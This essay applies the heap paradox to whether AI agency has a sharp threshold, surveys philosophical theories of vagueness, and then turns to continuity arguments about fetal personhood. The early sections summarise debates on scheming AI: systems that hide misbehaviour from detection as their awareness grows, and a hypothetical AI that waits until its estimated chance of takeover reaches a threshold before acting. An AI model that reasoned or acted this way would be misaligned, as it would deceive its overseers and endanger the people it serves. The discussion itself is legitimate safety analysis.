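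If companies made the same progress in 10,000 smaller steps, each with a tenth of the risk, the chance of avoiding failure would still be about 0.37, because the expected number of failures would still be one and *e*^(−1) is about 0.37. The figure of 0.999 is invented, and until someone estimates the actual risk in each step, neither the small size of the steps nor the calculation is a reason for reassurance or alarm.

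The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Without it, a 0.999 probability of success at each step is compatible with any overall probability from 0 to 0.999. If one hidden flaw would break the method at every step or at none, the overall probability is 0.999. If the method is certain to break at exactly one of the thousand steps, and each is equally likely to be the one, then every step is still 99.9% safe but the overall probability is 0.

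The book's image of a ladder in the dark resembles this second case. As Barak retells it, the climber earns a greater reward at each rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where the ladder ends. Barak objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a ladder. But the lower rungs of such a ladder would also feel safe, so a good record alone is not enough to support his objection. He also needs a reason to expect smaller explosions on the lower rungs, and offers one by claiming that failures will grow in size before they become fatal.

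The calculation leaves out this kind of learning because it treats the safety method as fixed. If people notice and repair 99 of every 100 breakdowns before taking the next step, the uncorrected risk per step falls to 0.00001, and the overall probability of success rises to 0.99. But if they can't detect any breakdown in the last 100 steps, the probability drops to about 0.90, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from those steps. The evidential claim is therefore most in doubt near the top of the row, where failures may be hardest to see.

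One of Barak's critics describes a scenario involving scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply. In this scenario, schemers above some capability level X can reliably avoid detection, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. They would learn the most from schemers just below X, but would often miss them, and might mistake a model that had learned to hide better for one that had stopped scheming.

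A commenter who had worked with Barak on scheming research similarly predicted that as models gain situational awareness, the rate of observed misbehaviour will go to zero, which will look like progress. Barak agrees that scheming is among the hardest problems to study but thinks researchers can learn useful things from current models, including that matters are getting worse. He also points out that many copies of many models will be running, so some are likely to be caught even if all of them calculate their chances correctly.

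Visible failures may not increase smoothly even when ability does. Another commenter imagines an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act only when the estimate reaches 23%. Observers would see nothing alarming for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acted on day 18, when its true chance was 18%. The company would learn something valuable, but only by running an 18% risk of disaster. If the AI waited for 99%, the same trick would make it act when its true chance was 94%.

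The commenter admits that nobody knows how a real system would decide, and Barak doubts that it would care only about takeover. Still, the example shows that behaviour can change at an exact threshold even when whatever underlies it changes gradually. That is enough to challenge the inference that gradual growth in capability will bring gradual warning.

Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too small. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that the book's scenario strings together so many improbable events that it is very unlikely. Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the story tries several paths and keeps backups, so it doesn't have to succeed at every step. His answer is sound, and the same reasoning supports Barak. Probabilities multiply in this way only when a single failure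 breaks the whole chain, which isn't the case for an AI with alternative plans or for engineers who can repair a failed safety method in time.

Risk would keep accumulating even after a successful first critical try. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that later tries would follow, and that the risk of each would have to shrink quickly enough. If the risk on the *n*th try is 1/*n*, counting from the second, the probability of surviving through try *N* is 1/*N*, which falls towards zero. If the risk is 1/*n*², the probability never falls below one half. Steady improvement in safety is therefore not enough by itself, because the risks must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small.

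### Earlier arguments about whether there is a threshold

Barak and his critics could set aside whether a sharp threshold exists, but two earlier writers addressed the question directly. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argued that a system either is an AGI or is not, with nothing in between. If he is right, tolerance is false for "AGI", because one small improvement somewhere in the sequence turns a system that is not an AGI into one that is.

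Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is similar to Turing completeness, the property of a computing system that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of it cannot carry out some computations, however much time it has. He thinks general intelligence requires both the capacity to model any kind of object and an algorithm that can use any such model for planning.

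Ruthenis doesn't expect the threshold to be easy to see. The new mechanism might at first control little of the system's behaviour, just as humans remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Researchers who tested such a "weak" AGI would mostly learn about its older problem-solving routines, and he expects their methods to fail once the new mechanism became dominant. Unlike the AI that waits for 23%, whose behaviour changes suddenly while its ability grows smoothly, this system could cross a sharp internal boundary while its outward ability grew smoothly, so a smooth curve of test results would not refute him.

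Critics replied that Turing completeness is a very low bar, since general-purpose computers passed it decades ago without becoming intelligent. Ruthenis answered that it is only a prerequisite for the planning algorithm. Another reader, who found it strange to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence, suggested a geometric series as a better comparison. The sum *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when *r* is 0.8 and 10*a* when *r* is 0.9, but it has no finite value when *r* is 1, so the comparison allows for both large gradual gains and an exact threshold. These comparisons show that a capacity could have a sharp threshold, but they are not evidence that intelligence has one. MIRI treats threshold effects as a guess, and this more cautious position is easier to defend.

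Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asked in 2024 whether there must be a first critical try at all. He ties it to the first time that AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He distinguishes four cases:

| Who could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| A single AI agent acting alone | People should try to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough |
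| Several agents that coordinate | Harder, because defence against one powerful agent may depend on other agents |
| Several agents that seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because blocking their communication would not be enough |
| Several agents that seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, because people have more time to notice and respond |

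"The first critical try" could refer to several different events, some of which may never happen. "Short" and "long" are also vague. Carlsmith would consider an uncoordinated takeover highly unlikely if every agent had to seek power at the same instant, but he becomes more worried as the period in which they can do so lengthens. He gives no exact cut-off and doesn't need one to tell a severe vulnerability from a negligible one.

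Carlsmith also distinguishes whether a critical try exists from how dangerous it is. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who wrongly assumed it contained no deadly poison could not learn from the mistake. Hardly anyone worries about this, because the assumption is almost certainly true. A critical try in AI is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. That depends on how much people can learn in safer conditions, so the argument again depends on the evidential claim.

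### Arguments over the word "AGI"

The arbitrary-line inference shows up mainly in arguments about labels. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that "AGI" has become almost useless as a term. The complaint is well founded if the word is ambiguous. One person may mean a machine that can do any office job and another a machine that can learn anything a person can, so a contract or forecast that just says "AGI" would be unclear. Writers can fix this by saying which they mean. Vagueness would be a much weaker ground for the complaint, because any replacement definition would have borderline cases too.

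Even if people dropped the word, the differences between AI systems would remain, and a definition of AGI that covered phone keyboards would still be wrong.

In September 2026 people disputed whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, and the dispute mixed several kinds of uncertainty. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of environments that humans can solve, the model scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputed the label.

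People can investigate which set-up gives the fairer comparison, since that is a question about measurement. Whether a high score on one test is enough for AGI depends on what the speaker means by the term. After settling both questions, they might still find that Astra is a borderline case, and no further test would then decide whether the term applies. Tests could still establish whether the model can break into computer networks or conceal what it is doing, which someone deciding how far to restrict it would need to know.

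## What theories of vagueness say about the missing threshold

Someone who calls GPT-6 Astra a borderline case of AGI means that no further test would settle whether it is AGI, but doesn't explain why. There may be a right answer that nobody can discover, no right answer, or an answer that is only partly true. Philosophers have built theories of vagueness on each of these ideas, and they disagree about whether a threshold of agency lies somewhere in the row from M0, the phone keyboard, to M1000, the system that runs a business for a year.

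### An exact cut-off that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that every vague word has an exact cut-off, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. The Stoic Chrysippus held a view of this kind in the third century BC, and its best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. Williamson's 1994 book *Vagueness* argues that there is a grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap, though we can never know which. Sorensen reaches the same view by rejecting the premise that one grain never matters. A review of his *Vagueness and Contradiction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him saying "Ouch!" when he notices that this commits him to a sharp threshold.

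If M487 is the first agent, the conditional "if M486 is not an agent, then M487 is not an agent" is false, and the other 999 conditionals are true. The argument fails because of that one false premise, and classical logic needs no revision.

Wright (1995) held in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must explain both why anyone should believe that the cut-offs exist and why nobody can locate them. Williamson's case for their existence rests largely on the success of classical logic. In his review of Kit Fine's *Vagueness: A Global Approach*, he points out that mathematics depends on classical logic, and that people constantly apply mathematical results to vague matters with remarkably few problems.

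His answer to the second is the margin-for-error argument. Suppose Ana judges by eye that a hall holds fewer than 200 people, and it holds 199. She is right, but she would have made the same judgement if it held 201, so she was right by luck and did not know that it held fewer than 200. To know something by an inexact method, she needs some room for error.

The same applies to the row. Suppose the cut-off falls between M486 and M487, and Ana believes that M486 is not an agent. M487 seems just the same to her, but she would be wrong to judge it the same way, so her belief about M486 is true by luck. Williamson's principle is that if someone knows that M*n* is not an agent, then M*n*+1 is not an agent either. To know that the cut-off falls between M486 and M487, Ana would have to know that M486 is not an agent. The principle would then imply that M487 is not an agent, which is false. So she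 cannot know where the cut-off falls.

This principle resembles tolerance but does not produce a paradox. If Ana knows that M300 is not an agent, then M301 is not an agent either. But it does not follow that she knows this about M301, so she cannot apply the principle again. People may find tolerance convincing because they confuse it with this weaker principle.

In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright objects that the argument explains too little, because people are unsure throughout a wide borderline area and not only beside the cut-off. If the cut-off is near M500 and the margin is one step, Ana could still know that M485 is not an agent. A margin of about 200 steps would cover the whole grey zone, but an epistemicist would then have to explain why her judgement is so coarse.

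Mahtani's *Williamson on inexact knowledge* (2008) argues that the reasoning fails where the relevant quantity could not easily have differed. The description of M486 is fixed, so it is hard to see how M486 could easily have had a little more agency. A defender can reply that the meaning of "agent" could easily have been different. If people had used the word slightly differently, the first agent might have been M480, and Ana would have called M486 a non-agent without noticing her mistake.

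Wright (2021) notes in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* that the margin-for-error argument, even if it works, shows at most that we could not locate a cut-off if there were one. The case that a cut-off exists therefore depends on classical logic and on some account of what fixes it.

Williamson says that how people use a word fixes its boundary, through a relationship too complex for anyone to work out. Critics reply that use sometimes seems evenly balanced. For example, speakers might be exactly as reluctant to call M500 an agent as to deny that it is one. Williamson answers that a statement is false by default if use does not make it true, so "M500 is an agent" would be false. Philosophers still dispute whether this answer works.

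Many people find the idea of a hidden cut-off hard to take seriously. According to the philosopher Hartry Field, nobody could rationally worry about having just crossed an exact line into old age. If competent speakers cannot rationally worry about such a threshold, perhaps they already know that there isn't one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an epistemicist reply based on betting. Someone who bets, for each of the thousand gaps in the row, that agency does not begin there must lose one bet, because if she won them all, M1000 would not be an agent, and it is. She should therefore give each gap some small probability of being where agency begins, such as 1/400 for each of the 400 gaps between M300 and M700. But this reply assumes that ordinary probability applies to vague questions, which the philosopher Stephen Schiffer denies.

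Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We hesitate to say yes or no, and we would still hesitate if we knew all the relevant facts about the glass, unlike when we are asked whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. Similarly, an engineer who had read every line of M500's code and every record of its behaviour might still not want to say whether it is an agent. An epistemicist can insist that the engineer lacks one fact, where the boundary lies, but it is odd that someone with complete knowledge of the machine and of English would not know it.

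If epistemicists are right, there is an exact threshold of agency, and the conclusion of the no-threshold inference is false. The threshold would still be of little use to people worried about AI, because nobody could find it and M487 would differ from M486 only by the usual tiny improvement. Its location would also depend partly on how people use a word, whereas the point at which AI systems could defeat humanity depends on what the systems can do and how well people can defend themselves.

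### A cut-off in no particular place

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. Fine invents a word, "nice", that applies to numbers above 15 and does not apply to numbers below 13. The word's meaning leaves open whether 14 is nice. On this view, the use of "agent" similarly settles whether M0 and M1000 are agents but leaves open whether M500 is.

Such gaps can be filled in different ways. Fine calls a sentence true if it is true on every permissible way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on every such way, and neither otherwise. This theory is called supervaluationism, and truth in this sense is called "super-truth".

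Suppose that people may put the line between non-agents and agents in any of the 400 gaps from M300 to M700. The verdicts are then as follows:

| Statement | Permissible lines that make it true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M300 is not an agent | 400 of 400 | True |
| M500 is not an agent | 200 of 400 | Neither |
| M500 either is or is not an agent | 400 of 400 | True |
| If M500 is not an agent, then M501 is not | 399 of 400 | Neither |
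| The last non-agent is M500 | 1 of 400 | Neither |
| Some system in the row is the last non-agent | 400 of 400 | True |
| One small improvement never turns a non-agent into an agent | 0 of 400 | False |

The universal premise of the heap argument is false, because every permissible line falls between some system and the next. But none of the thousand conditionals is false. Six hundred are true, and the 400 in the grey zone are neither true nor false, since each fails on exactly one permissible line. Fine suspects that people accept the universal premise partly because the step that fails changes from one permissible line to another. People check each step, find none that definitely fails, and conclude that none fails.

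The theory also handles statements about several borderline cases together. "M500 is an agent but M501 is not" comes out false, as it should, because M501 is the more capable system and no permissible line counts M500 as an agent and leaves out M501. Fine calls such relationships "penumbral connections". His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. It is unclear whether the blob is pink and unclear whether it is red, but it is plainly false that it is both.

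Critics call the supervaluationist treatment of the cut-off a trick. Normally, if something in a row has a property, some particular thing in the row has it. But a supervaluationist asserts "there is a last non-agent in the row" and, when asked which system it is, explains that she doesn't mean there is really a sharp threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection as a worry about the statement's "ontological honesty", that is, about whether she believes in the thing she says exists.

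Supervaluationists answer that the objection confuses two claims. The first, which they accept, is that it is true that some system is the last non-agent. The second, which they deny, is that some particular system can truly be called the last non-agent. Only the second would make "agent" precise. Similarly, it can be certain that some lottery ticket will win although no particular ticket is certain to win. But a lottery eventually produces a winner, whereas on Fine's theory nothing ever picks out the last non-agent, so critics can reasonably say that the comparison does not answer their objection.

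Fine compares vague sentences with ambiguous ones. If John has gone to the river bank to fish, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means, although neither half is true on both readings. Michael Tye objects that a sentence is not yet true just because it would be true if someone made it precise. Rosanna Keefe accepts that some results of the theory are counterintuitive, but argues that it does better overall than its rivals.

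Fine later changed his mind, and in *The possibility of vagueness* he proposes that vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and never to a single one. He would not call M500 by itself a borderline case, but he would accept that the row as a whole is indeterminate. Williamson's review points out a drawback of Fine's new logic, which is that we can't go from "if she is in Amsterdam or Berlin, she is happy" to "if she is in Amsterdam, she is happy".

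On the 1975 theory, the claim "these systems become agents at some point" is true, even though no answer to "at which point?" is true. Being unable to name the point is therefore not evidence against the claim, contrary to what the no-threshold inference assumes. There are 400 permissible lines to choose from, but M10 is a non-agent on all of them.

### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists think that a statement can be partly true. In the most common version, degrees of truth run from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). If "M*n* is not an agent" is true to degree 1 − *n*/1000, then it is completely true for M0, true to degree 0.75 for M250, half true for M500 and completely false for M1000.

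The theory needs a rule for conditionals, and a standard choice comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If Q is at least as true as P, "if P then Q" is completely true. Otherwise it falls short of complete truth by the amount that Q falls short of P:

degree of "if P then Q" = 1 − (degree of P − degree of Q).

Neighbouring systems in the row differ by 0.001, so every conditional is true to degree 0.999. The starting claim that M0 is not an agent is true to degree 1, but the conclusion that M1000 is not an agent is true to degree 0.

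Each use of modus ponens can lower the conclusion's degree of truth by up to 0.001, so a thousand uses can lower it from 1 to 0. These losses add up, whereas the calculation about AI safety multiplies the chances of avoiding each independent risk, which leaves a 0.37 chance of success.

Degree theorists disagree over whether the heap argument fails because of its premises or its reasoning. On one definition, an argument is valid if completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion. The heap argument is then valid, but its premises are not quite true. Kenton Machina proposed instead that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. The heap argument is invalid on his definition, because every premise has a degree of truth of at least 0.999 and the conclusion has a degree of truth of 0.

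Either way, the theory explains why the argument is so persuasive. Each conditional is very nearly true, and people treat it as completely true. The figures can also be adjusted to fit the clear cases. If "M*n* is not an agent" stays completely true up to M300 and then falls evenly to 0 at M700, every conditional in the grey zone is true to degree 0.9975 and the rest are completely true.

An obvious difficulty is precision, since someone who assigns 0.5 to M500 has to explain why the figure is not 0.48. Mark Sainsbury complains that the theory replaces one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible reply, that repeating a bad idea sometimes does improve it. For example, a polygon with many short sides is a good model of a circle, even though a single straight line is a poor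 one. On this reading, the numbers are a model of vagueness, and nobody has to believe that M500 is in fact exactly half an agent.

Agency has several dimensions, which raises a further problem. A single scale of truth implies that we can always compare how agentic two systems are, even if one makes better plans and the other controls more money. In 1975, Fine doubted that degrees between 0 and 1 make much sense for words such as "chair" and "game", which also depend on several factors.

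Combined statements are another problem. On the usual rule, "P and Q" is only as true as the less true of P and Q. "M500 is an agent but M501 is not" then gets a degree of 0.499, although it should be completely false. Williamson (2016) makes the same point with two piles of sand that match grain for grain, each a borderline heap. "There's a heap on the right and no heap on the left" comes out half true, although it implies a difference that doesn't exist.

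Dorothy Edgington's version avoids this because the degree of truth of a combined statement doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts. Her degrees behave like probabilities, so "P and Q" can have degree 0 when P and Q each have degree 0.5. The heap argument is then valid, but the tiny shortfalls from full truth in its premises add up.

On a degree theory, "not an agent" can become gradually less true along the row, with no sharp change at any point. The theory does not specify which degree matters, so someone who needs a yes-or-no answer must choose one. An explanation in *Vagueness* (Égré 2026) weakens the argument that a word needs cut-offs to be useful. Hearing someone described as tall does not rule out any particular height but makes greater heights more probable. Learning that a system is an agent could likewise make it more likely to be M900 than M400 without ruling out M400.

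### Boundaries that move

Contextualists think that the boundary of a vague word shifts as people use it, much as the horizon moves with an observer. The horizon is always a definite distance from her, but she can never reach it by walking towards it.

Hans Kamp, who founded the approach in 1981, took the context to be the set of statements that a speaker has already accepted. If she has just agreed that M500 is not an agent, she must say the same of M501, which barely differs from it. Each conditional is therefore true when she considers it. But Kamp argued that the universal premise is false, because accepting it alongside the other premises would make her context contradictory, with M1000 counted as both an agent and a non-agent. This requires an unusual rule for "every", under which a general statement can be false although all its instances are true.

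Diana Raffman proposed a more psychological version in 1994. If a speaker works up the row, says "not an agent" as far as M540, and switches at M541, Raffman suggested that the switch also changes how the speaker sees the neighbouring cases. The speaker would now call M540, M530 and perhaps M520 agents, despite denying it moments before. M540 and M541 fall on the same side both before and after the switch, so the speaker never separates them within one context. Experiments that vary the order of the cases could test whether people do this. On Raffman's view, the heap argument seems sound only because we overlook the change of context between its steps.

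Delia Graff Fara connected the shifts to a speaker's interests. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard has little reason to distinguish two trees of nearly the same height, and even less while she is comparing them directly. She therefore treats them alike, and the boundary of "tall" never falls between the two trees she is comparing. Fara was also an epistemicist, who believed that the boundary is sharp and unknowable. On her view, "M500 is an agent" could be true when an accountant decides which programs may make payments and false when a biologist compares programs with animals.

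Jason Stanley objected that a speaker can keep the context fixed by saying "If that is an agent, then that is too, and if that is, then that is", and so on down the row. The word "agent" occurs only once, so it seems to keep a single meaning throughout, as "tired now" does in "Jack is tired now and Jill is too". Raffman replied that the standard for "big" changes in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", although the word occurs only once.

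Her reply is plausible for words with an obvious comparison class, but critics have other objections. Sainsbury suggests presenting the conditionals in random order, so that no sequence of similar cases pushes the listener into a shift. A more fundamental objection is that the heap argument's statements about M0 to M1000 would conflict even if nobody considered them in turn. Contextualists may explain why people find the argument convincing without showing which statement is false.

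Raffman's later multiple range theory holds that a vague word has many equally correct stopping places even within a single context. If one competent speaker stops saying "not an agent" at M450 and another stops at M550, "M500 is not an agent" is false relative to the first speaker's use of the word and true relative to the second's. Every such use has a last non-agent, so the universal premise is false relative to all of them.

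This resembles supervaluationism, but Raffman doesn't require a true statement to hold on every way of using the word. She also distinguishes a stopping place from a boundary, which speakers would be mistaken to ignore. If one speaker stops at M450, other speakers don't have to stop there.

### Third values, contradictions and incoherent rules

Other theorists reject the idea that every statement is either true or false but not both. In a three-valued logic, "M500 is an agent" is indefinite. If the same holds for M301 through M699, the 400 conditionals from M300 to M700 are indefinite, and the argument fails because some of its premises are not true. Fine's objection about the pink and red blob applies here too, since the usual rule for "and" makes "the blob is pink and red" indefinite when it should be false.

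Glut theorists hold instead that borderline statements are both true and false. On one version, a statement is true if at least one permissible line makes it true. "M699 is not an agent" is then true, because a line between M699 and M700 makes it true. "If M699 is not an agent, then M700 is not" is also true, because any earlier line makes M699 an agent, and a conditional with a false first part counts as true. But no permissible line makes "M700 is not an agent" true. Modus ponens therefore leads from two truths to a plain falsehood, so glut theorists reject it for vague words and accept all thousand conditionals as true. Most Western philosophers find true contradictions unacceptable, but the theory is a formal mirror image of supervaluationism, so an objection to one often has a counterpart for the other.

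Wright instead models his response on intuitionism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics whose members accept that something exists only if they could in principle produce an example. He rejects the universal premise because it leads to an absurdity. In intuitionistic logic, it doesn't follow that some particular step fails, so he can reject the premise without claiming that the row contains a sharp cut-off. Critics may feel that he has declined to answer a reasonable question, but Wright thinks the demand for an answer depends on an unjustified assumption that every borderline statement is already true or false.

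Michael Dummett argued in 1975 that some vague words are incoherent, including words we apply by observation, such as colour words. If two patches look exactly alike, the rules for "red" require us to call both red or neither. But a series of patches can run from red to orange even though each patch looks the same as the next, so the rules also require us to call an orange patch red. If "agent" had rules like these, the heap argument would reveal a defect in the word rather than a false premise.

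"Agent" is probably not such a word, because people judge agency by reasoning about what a system does, and two systems that seem alike at a glance may differ on inspection. The wider problem for Dummett's view is that people use vague words successfully all the time without drawing absurd conclusions from them.

### The edges of the grey zone

Most of these theories divide the row into clear non-agents, unclear cases and clear agents. If the unclear cases run from M301 to M699, there is a sharp line between M300 and M301 and another between M699 and M700, so the theory has two implausible boundaries instead of one. "Borderline case of an agent" is itself vague, so nobody can say exactly where the unclear cases start, just as nobody can say exactly where agency starts. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

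The problem also produces a new heap argument. M0 is definitely not an agent. It seems that if a system is definitely not an agent, one small improvement never changes that. It would follow that M1000 is definitely not an agent. Adding a category for borderline cases of borderline cases only creates more edges. Dividing the row into five categories gives four edges, and the same question arises at each.

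Degree theorists still face a sharp line where statements stop being completely true. If "M300 is not an agent" is true to degree 1 and "M301 is not an agent" to degree 0.9975, the line falls between them. Supervaluationists face a similar problem because it is not clear exactly which lines are permissible. In 1975, Fine responded by treating "permissible" as vague too. One acceptable range of lines might run from M300 to M700, and another from M290 to M715. "M295 is definitely not an agent" would be true on the first range but not on the second. The ranges could themselves be vague, and so on at each higher level, though Fine doubted that anybody has clear intuitions beyond the second or third.

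Tye responded by describing his three categories in language that is itself vague, so that he never commits to exact edges. Sainsbury dropped the categories and compared falling under a vague word to being drawn to a magnetic pole rather than fitting into a pigeonhole. Some philosophers, including Wright, deny that higher-order vagueness exists. Raffman points out that ordinary speakers never talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders reply that speakers rarely say "she knows that she knows" either, but that it still means something.

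Epistemicists have an easier time here. They hold that every system in the row either is an agent or is not, so they do not need a zone where it is neither true nor false that a system is an agent. *Précis of 'Vagueness'* (Williamson 1997) argues that the epistemicist explanation of our ignorance also predicts higher-order vagueness. Suppose again that M487 is the first agent and that the margin for error is one step. Then nobody can know of any system after M485 that it is a non-agent. Knowing that one knows this requires a further margin, so nobody can know that they know it of any system after M484. Each further level loses another step, and the limits of what we know are as hard to find as the cut-off itself.

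Because of higher-order vagueness, M300 and M700 can only roughly mark the edges of the unclear zone in the row of AI systems. People who agree that M500 is unclear may disagree about whether M310 is, without either side being mistaken about the facts. A theory of meaning does not settle the practical question of how to act when those edges are themselves unclear.

### Points of agreement and dissent

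Williamson thinks it very likely that every solution to the paradox will be hard to accept in some way, and that each main theory will keep supporters who find it easier to accept than its rivals. Égré favours the view that vagueness comes partly from open meanings and partly from imperfect knowledge, and calls the purely epistemic view controversial.

An argument about AI agency can proceed without settling this dispute. Epistemicists, supervaluationists, degree theorists, contextualists and most defenders of three-valued and glut logics all hold that M0 is not an agent, that M1000 is one, and that the heap argument fails to show otherwise. They disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and only epistemicists conclude that "agent" has one fixed, exact cut-off in the ordinary sense. Fara, by contrast, lets the cut-off move with the speaker's interests. None of them infers from the lack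 of a visible cut-off that the two ends of the row are alike.

Unger and Wheeler, by contrast, accept the upward argument and conclude that "agent", like "heap", applies to nothing. If Dummett's view extends to "agent", the rules for using the word conflict. Frege and Russell held that logic does not apply to vague words, and Willard Van Orman Quine thought it worth giving up such words to keep logic simple. These are all claims about words, so none of them changes how much M1000 differs from M0.

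## The same argument about embryos, fetuses and persons

People have used the heap argument in the abortion debate for decades. A fertilised egg, or zygote, grows into an embryo, then a fetus (the usual name from about the ninth week) and finally a newborn child, and it never looks very different from the day before. Nearly everyone agrees that the newborn has moral status, meaning that its interests count morally for its own sake, but many people doubt that the zygote does.

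### The argument from continuity

In *A Defense of Abortion*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) described the argument she thought opponents of abortion used most often. According to this argument, human development is continuous from conception through birth into childhood, so any later point chosen as the start of personhood is arbitrary. Opponents conclude that the fetus is a person from conception, or at least that we had better say so.

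Thomson replied that an acorn also develops continuously into an oak tree, and it doesn't follow that acorns are oak trees. This shows that the inference fails, but not that its conclusion is false. She thought the prospects for drawing a line "look dim", and that the fetus probably becomes a person well before birth, because by the tenth week it already has a face, limbs, internal organs and detectable brain activity. She denied only that a newly fertilised egg is a person, but she assumed for the sake of argument that it is, to show that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body.

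As with heaps, the argument also works in both directions. McBrayer shows in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion* that the same small steps lead back from a sixteen-year-old who is a person to a person at conception, and forward from a zygote that is not a person to a sixteen-year-old who is not one either.

### A change of kind at conception

Careful opponents of abortion do not rely on continuity alone. Roger Wertheimer (1971), in *Understanding the Abortion Argument*, admitted that if they did, their case would be no better than a proof that Richard Nixon was bald. But they have an independent reason to draw the line at fertilisation, which seems to begin a particular object, a human body, whose history anyone can trace forward without a break. Neither the sperm nor the egg is that object, just as neither a sodium atom nor a chlorine atom is salt.

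John Noonan (1970), in *An Almost Absolute Value in History*, offered two further grounds for drawing the line at conception. The first is that the new being receives its genetic code then, and he held that any being with a human genetic code is human. The second is a jump in probabilities. A sperm cell has less than one chance in 200 million of developing into a reasoning being, whereas a fertilised egg, on his figures, has about four chances in five of reaching birth. He used this jump to argue that the line marks an "objective discontinuity", a real difference between its two sides, and so is not arbitrary. He did not claim that the jump proves the embryo is human.

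The jump in probability at fertilisation is much smaller for the egg than for the sperm. An ovulated egg with sperm already around it has fairly good odds of developing into a child an hour before fertilisation, and fertilisation raises them by far less than a factor of 200 million. Noonan's figure for losses also looks too low, since later estimates are nearer half of all fertilised eggs. He wrote that his argument would be different if only one conceived child in ten came to term, so a survival rate of about half weakens it but doesn't meet his own condition for giving it up.

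In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1996, first published in 1973), Mary Anne Warren objects to the step from genes to rights. "Human" can mean a member of the species or a full member of the moral community. A zygote's genetic code shows that it is human in the biological sense, but the principle that killing innocent humans is wrong is self-evident only in the moral sense. An argument that shifts between the two senses fails because "human" is ambiguous, whether or not "person" is vague.

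Wertheimer describes a hard question that opponents of abortion can still put to everyone else. They ask a defender of abortion to name the earliest stage at which killing the fetus would be wrong, then ask what difference between that stage and the one just before it could justify forbidding the act at one and permitting it at the other. If the answer is birth, they compare a baby born in its twenty-fifth week and now in an incubator with a fetus in its thirty-seventh week in the womb, which is better developed and no less independent. Michael Tooley, who defended abortion, wrote in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) that people on his side often misread this challenge. Opponents need not claim that continuity makes the newborn and the zygote alike, because they ask only for a morally relevant difference between them.

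That demand is fair for a newborn and a zygote, but it is fair for two neighbouring stages only if a great difference in how we may treat two beings requires a great difference between them. Wertheimer admits that societies ignore this principle when they grant legal rights on an eighteenth or twenty-first birthday, because a less arbitrary test of maturity would be more trouble than it was worth. He thinks killing is different because a misplaced line would cause deaths on a colossal scale. High stakes are a reason to place a line carefully, but they don't make neighbouring stages less alike or show that the earliest candidate is the right one. A ban from conception also places a heavy burden on pregnant women, so drawing the line too early is a serious mistake too.

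### Fertilisation takes about a day

Conception is itself a process. A sperm binds to the egg's outer coat and passes through it, and the membranes of the two cells fuse. The egg then completes an unfinished division, and for most of the following day the mother's and father's chromosomes stay in two separate bundles. They come together at about 20 to 24 hours, shortly before the first cell division. The embryo's own genes do little until the second or third day.

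Lawmakers have had to choose among these moments. In 1987 the Australian state of Victoria allowed certain experiments on an egg that a sperm had entered, but only until the two sets of chromosomes came together. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 originally treated fertilisation as incomplete until a two-cell zygote appeared, but also protected eggs still being fertilised. Although the two legislatures agreed about the biology, they put the end of fertilisation at different points.

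The number of individuals may remain unsettled for some time after fertilisation. Noonan noted that for about twenty days the fertilised egg may split into twins, or combine with another to form a single organism, though he thought the probability too small to matter. Some philosophers conclude that no particular human being exists until twinning is no longer possible. Opponents reply that a flatworm cut in half becomes two flatworms, and nobody infers that there was no flatworm before the cut.

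Those who put the line at conception have two replies to the point about timing. The first is to choose the start of the process. Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Conception* (2020), which defends the Catholic position, takes the ordinary meaning of the word to be the "very beginning". This narrows the doubt to minutes, but leaves open whether the process begins when the sperm touches the egg, when it enters or when the membranes fuse. The second and better reply is that the doubt hardly matters in practice, except in laboratories that handle eggs and sperm. One unclear day is less than half of one per cent of a pregnancy of about 266 days, and nobody has an abortion on that day because nobody yet knows of the pregnancy.

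I find this second reply convincing, but someone who accepts a blurred edge at conception can no longer reject birth or viability just because their edges are blurred. Birth is also a fairly sharp event, and opponents of abortion reject it as the threshold because they think a change of place is morally unimportant. To defend conception, they must likewise show that what happens then is morally important as well as quick.

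### Criteria, clusters and degrees

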